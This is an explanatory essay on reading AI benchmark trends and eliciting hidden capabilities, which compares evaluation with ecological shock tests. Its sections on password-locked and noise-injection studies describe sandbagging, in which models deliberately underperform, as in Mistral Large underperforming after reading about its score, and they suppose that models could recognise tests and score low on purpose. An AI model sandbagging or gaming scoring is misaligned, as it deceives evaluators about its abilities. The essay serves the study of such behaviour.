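The trend in scores reflects what developers chose to train for. Epoch AI found faster progress on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. Computers can check answers in these fields, which makes them natural targets for reinforcement learning, where models are rewarded for successful attempts. Progress did not accelerate on WeirdML V2, where models had no external tools, a setting recent training has not focused on. Epoch could have missed a change, because it had only about a year of data on that benchmark from before reasoning models. Still, a composite score that leans towards mathematics and programming would exaggerate how fast models are improving at everything else.

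Rising spending also makes the benchmark trend harder to interpret. METR sent four researchers to Anthropic for 11 weeks to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's research. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), they concluded that progress, judged by well-specified tests, was very roughly twice as fast as in earlier years, mostly because of help from AI models. Anthropic redacted the most important evidence. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, by Naam, a critic of such forecasts, cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. Both explanations predict the same upward bend in benchmark scores, so the scores alone can't distinguish between them.

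The public record also leaves out models, and these gaps depend on companies' decisions about what to release, unlike the gaps that clouds left in satellite data on tropical forests. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that someone looking only at Anthropic's public models could argue that its pace had barely changed apart from one step, but thinks the unreleased models make that argument untenable. A released model may also be weaker than the one that evaluators saw. *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, also by thezvi, quotes a statement that METR had tested an early version of one Anthropic model with stronger AI research abilities than the version that went on sale.

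OpenAI has proposed that developers compare their base models, before any further training, on the logarithm of perplexity, which leaves out most of the later work on a model. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen before. A perplexity of 10 means the model is as uncertain about the next piece of text as if it were choosing among ten equally likely options. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, OpenAI's figures show little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years apart. Yet OpenAI's o3, released eight months before GPT-5.2, was already about 25 points above GPT-4 on Epoch's index. On thezvi's reading, nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period came from training after the base model was finished.

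That reading depends on a weak measurement. OpenAI concedes it had little unseen text to test on, the way a model splits text into pieces affects the result, and the researcher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the graph is an artefact. If the figures are right, they show how much benchmark scores can change while the base model barely improves. They don't settle whether the later training created new abilities or brought out ones the base model already had. The pattern also did not last, as perplexity improved sharply between GPT-5.2 and GPT-6.2.

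High benchmark scores do not guarantee good work either. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch's own office. None met Epoch's standard for employees, including the two that top its index. Naam makes the same point on a larger scale with internal figures from Google and OpenAI. He estimates that the 80% horizon on real tasks is about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after raising OpenAI's figure to allow for ambiguous or impossible requests. Estimates based on benchmark scores are 41 and 33 times higher, respectively.

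Those gaps probably overstate how much less the models can do. Staff with a deadline may write a vague request, try once and give up, and they may hand harder jobs to a model as it improves. Office records therefore measure what people get from a model in ordinary use, not the most that a determined evaluator could get. Ordinary use should matter to a company deciding whether to replace a team, while someone worried about misuse by a patient, well-funded group should care more about the maximum.

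### Elicitation as a procedure

METR's measurements already include some elicitation. Its staff first try the model on a small set of practice tasks, where they choose a harness (the software that gives the model tools and manages its steps) and fix failures unrelated to ability. They then run the model six times on each task in a separate, larger set, with a limit on time and text. Keeping the sets separate prevents them from tuning the harness to the tasks used for the measurement. Afterwards they check whether the limit was too tight and whether the model exploited flaws in the scoring instead of doing the task.

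Someone had to intervene to produce each score in a benchmark trend, whereas sea temperatures can be recorded by observation alone. Only the trend's readers are passive observers, since they can't run the model again or tell how much of a rise came from the model and how much from the evaluator.

Repeated attempts are the simplest way to get more out of a model. If it succeeds on a share p of attempts, the chance of at least one success in n independent attempts is

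1 − (1 − p)^n

A model with a 50% success rate across many tasks may have very different chances of success on each one. METR says that GPT-5, whose 50% time horizon is about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeds on roughly a third of tasks that take people 90 minutes to 3 hours, always fails on another third, and gets mixed results on the rest. If it succeeds half the time on the mixed tasks, one attempt at each task solves 50% of all the tasks. Six attempts at each, with a perfect way to pick out correct answers, solve about 66%, whereas they would solve almost all of the tasks if the model had a 50% chance on each. More attempts would not help with the tasks it always fails, which would need a different prompt, tool or harness.

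Evaluators can also learn by taking help away. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* describes a test in which GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, had to answer without a chain of thought, the written reasoning that normally comes first. Its 50% time horizon was between 8 minutes and 1 hour, and probably between 15 and 40 minutes. The range is wide because Astra solved nearly all the tasks. An earlier forecast, based on data from 2019 to April 2026, predicted that such horizons could pass 7 minutes by 2028. Even the low end of the estimate for Astra exceeds that, so extrapolating the trend gave too late a date.

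### Recovering an ability that someone has hidden

An evaluator who elicits only modest performance from a model can't tell whether the model can do better. To test how well elicitation works, researchers need models whose true ability they know. The 2024 study *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* provided such models.

*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024) trained models to imitate a much weaker model unless the prompt contained a password, then tried to recover their full ability without the password. Fine-tuning on a few good demonstrations was often enough. Reinforcement learning also often worked when the researchers could score a model's attempts but had no correct ones to show it.

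The researchers doubt that their success carries over to naturally hidden abilities. A locked model has been trained on the strong behaviour, so it may be more likely to show a trace of it even without the password, which training can then reinforce. A model with a naturally hidden ability might never show it, leaving reinforcement learning with nothing to reward. The result also depends on how thoroughly the researchers locked the model, and the study did not cover developers who deliberately protect a hidden ability from fine-tuning. It shows that modest fine-tuning can undo one kind of concealment when researchers already know that a model has a hidden ability.

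Another test disturbs the model in a way that looks much more like a shock. In *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models* (2024), researchers added random noise to a model's weights, the numbers that are set in training and determine its behaviour. Sandbagging means deliberately performing below one's ability. The researchers studied models prompted to underperform and two password-locked models, one trained on mathematics problems and the other on questions about hazardous knowledge. They also had the model Mistral Large read documents that led it to underperform on school mathematics without being instructed to.

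A model normally performs worse the more noise is added. But the researchers found that some noise could raise the sandbagging models' scores, which they attribute to the noise disrupting the underperformance while leaving most of the ability intact.

An invented example shows when this can work. Suppose a model can score 80% but hides its ability and scores 20%. Noise of strength s leaves a fraction e^(−s²) of the ability and a fraction e^(−s²/r²) of the tendency to hide it, where r measures how robust the hiding is compared with the ability. Ignoring lucky guesses, the score is

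80% × e^(−s²) × (1 − 0.75e^(−s²/r²))

| Noise strength s | Model that hides nothing | Fragile hiding (r = 0.3) | Robust hiding (r = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 20% | 20% |
| 0.3 | 73% | 53% | 19% |
| 0.5 | 62% | 59% | 18% |
| 1 | 29% | 29% | 12% |

With fragile hiding, the score triples, which an evaluator would find hard to explain without a concealed ability. But it peaks at about 60%, so the test gives only a lower bound on what the model can do. With robust hiding, the score falls steadily, as it would in a weak model that hides nothing, so an evaluator who saw no rise could not rule out a concealed ability.

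### What elicitation shares with a shock test

The following comparison with ecology is original analysis. It is strongest on experimental control. When an experimenter times and measures a shock, the recovery depends much less on the weather than natural fluctuations do. An AI evaluator gains a similar advantage by changing one thing at a time.

Suppose last year's model scored 40% with last year's harness, and this year's model scores 70% with a new harness. The published trend shows a gain of 30 points, but the two scores alone can't show how much of it came from the model and how much from the harness. To separate them, the evaluator runs the old model with the new harness and gets 60%, then runs the new model with the old harness and gets 50%. So 20 of the 30 points came from the harness and 10 from the model.

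These comparisons get harder over time. When METR (2026) moved to new tasks and new testing software, it re-estimated the horizons of 14 out of 33 models. Developers no longer offered some of the others, and some would have needed large changes to the harness. Most of the new estimates fell inside the old confidence intervals, so the change did not overturn the trend. But nobody can repeat the test on a model that is no longer publicly available, so readers have only the existing record, as a climatologist does with an ancient sediment core.

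In both fields, a weak probe that finds nothing is poor evidence that there is nothing to find. If a model fails all six attempts at a task, its true success rate could still be as high as 39%, at the usual 95% confidence level. After 100 failures, the limit drops to about 3%. These limits apply only to the prompt and harness the evaluator used. A thoroughly locked model could fail a thousand times without the password and still have the ability, just as repeated shocks to the adult fish would never have revealed the juveniles' slow recovery.

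A probe that is too strong can also mislead. A large dilution can push a healthy culture out of its basin of attraction, and heavy fine-tuning can teach a model something it could not do before. The evaluator would then credit the original model with an ability the test created. To help rule this out, the evaluator can apply the same fine-tuning to a comparable model known to lack the ability. If both models score equally well, a high score is not evidence that the original model had a hidden ability.

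The probe can change its subject in subtler ways. Cyanobacteria adapted to strong light during an experiment without aiming to influence the result, whereas a model that recognises a test might change its behaviour for that purpose. Mistral Large underperformed after reading about the consequences of its score, without being told to. Watching benchmark trends does not avoid this problem, because benchmarks are also tests. If successive models became better at recognising tests and underperforming on them, their scores could stay flat while their abilities grew.

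An earlier test can spoil a later one, just as diluting a culture again before it has recovered can spoil the second measurement. If benchmark questions end up in the training data, the next model may have memorised the answers. METR therefore keeps some tasks private, and when it tests openly available models, it looks for a hosting company that retains no data.

Evaluators have one large advantage over ecologists. If they hold a model's weights, they can make as many identical copies as they like. They can fine-tune one, add noise to another and keep a third untouched as a control, then delete the altered copies. Kaul had eight vessels of cyanobacteria and could not make identical copies of them at will.

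### Why a recovery rate has no direct counterpart

A shock test measures how fast a system recovers. Most elicitation doesn't show this because it measures a level of capability, such as a score or the longest task a model can complete.

In ordinary use, a model's recovery from a shock is uninformative. Its weights stay fixed, so a new conversation starts from the same point however badly the last one went. This is a kind of recovery, but it is instant in every model, so it cannot show a trend that warns of a tipping point. If someone adds noise to the weights, the change lasts until someone reverses it, so the recovery rate λ is zero even in a model that is nowhere near a tipping point. An AI agent that keeps notes between tasks is a less clear case, because a bad note could affect its work for a while and then matter less as newer notes replace it. But that would be a recovery of the agent's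 behaviour, and would be of little use for predicting what its successor will be able to do.

Passive indicators do not apply to benchmark trends either. They require a single system with a stable state, but the points on Epoch's frontier belong to different models, often from different companies. There are also only a handful of points each year. When a model scores above the line, nothing pulls its score back toward it. The autocorrelation of these points would therefore depend on release schedules and training methods, not on how slowly anything recovers.

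The largest difference is that no theorem connects a model's response to noise, prompts or fine-tuning with a coming jump in ability, the way one links λ to a fold. A jump can also come from outside the model. In the invented case above, the new harness alone raised the old model's score from 40% to 60%. The model's weights did not change, so measuring them beforehand would not have shown a loss of stability.

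No theorem supports benchmark trends either. A doubling time is a pattern in past data, and it lasts only as long as developers keep finding ways to continue it. Naam quotes a rule of thumb that the 80% horizon doubles with every five-point gain on Epoch's index. At 14 points a year, the horizon would double about every four months, which is also the pace that Newsroom America gives for METR's earlier tasks. This agreement offers limited reassurance because both measures draw heavily on programming, where developers have concentrated their training. Both could slow down together if that training stopped producing gains.

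### Relearning speed

The closest thing to a recovery rate is how fast a model relearns an ability that developers have removed, such as knowledge that would help someone build a weapon. An evaluator can measure this by fine-tuning the model on relevant examples and recording how much training it takes to restore the ability.

The mathematics is even similar in a simple case. Let x be the distance of one weight from its best value for the task, and suppose that the error on the training examples grows as ½hx², where h is a constant. Standard training moves the weight a small step downhill each time, and after n steps the distance is

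x₀(1 − ηh)^n ≈ x₀e^(−ηhn)

where x₀ is the starting distance and η is the learning rate, which sets the size of the steps. This has the same form as the recovery of a population, with steps in place of days and ηh in place of λ.

But the number of steps means little on its own, because the evaluator chooses the learning rate, η. If ηh is 0.01, the distance halves in 69 steps. Doubling η cuts that to 34, although the model has not changed. The constant h depends on the training examples, which the evaluator also chooses. By contrast, a culture of cyanobacteria grows back at a rate that depends on its cells and surroundings.

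The number of fine-tuning steps a model needs to regain a removed ability is useful when compared with a control. Suppose the altered model regains the ability after 100 steps, while a similar model that never had it needs 10,000 steps with the same examples and settings. Most of the ability must have survived the attempt to remove it. If both models need about 10,000 steps, the removal worked roughly as well as never teaching the ability, at least against this kind of fine-tuning. Better examples might still restore the ability in fewer steps.

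A fast return therefore suggests that a lake's clear state can withstand disturbance, but in a model it suggests that a dangerous ability is still there and that the safeguard is shallow. A slow return would worry a lake manager but reassure a developer. Relearning speed also need not change before a new ability appears, because it describes an ability that the model once had, and the next model may gain one that no earlier model had.

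### Rare successes as an early sign

Repeated attempts may come closer to giving early warning. Suppose three successive models succeed at a task once in 1,000 attempts, once in 100 and once in 10. These are the chances that an evaluator sees at least one success:

| Success rate | In 6 attempts | In 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.6% | 63% |
| 1 in 100 | 6% | Over 99% |
| 1 in 10 | 47% | Over 99% |

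An evaluator who makes only six attempts will probably miss the ability in the first two models and may then see it appear suddenly in the third, because six attempts are too few to detect a steady rise. With 1,000 attempts, the evaluator will more likely than not see the ability in the first model and can follow it from there.

This would show the evaluator that the task is within reach, but not when models will do it reliably. The success rate might keep growing tenfold with each model or stall at 1 in 100, and the evaluator could only guess which from past experience with similar tasks. The method also needs a quick way to recognise a success. A computer can check 1,000 attempts at a programming task overnight, but when METR asked models to design evaluations, its researchers had to judge the results themselves, and people are unlikely to read 1,000 of them to find a good one.
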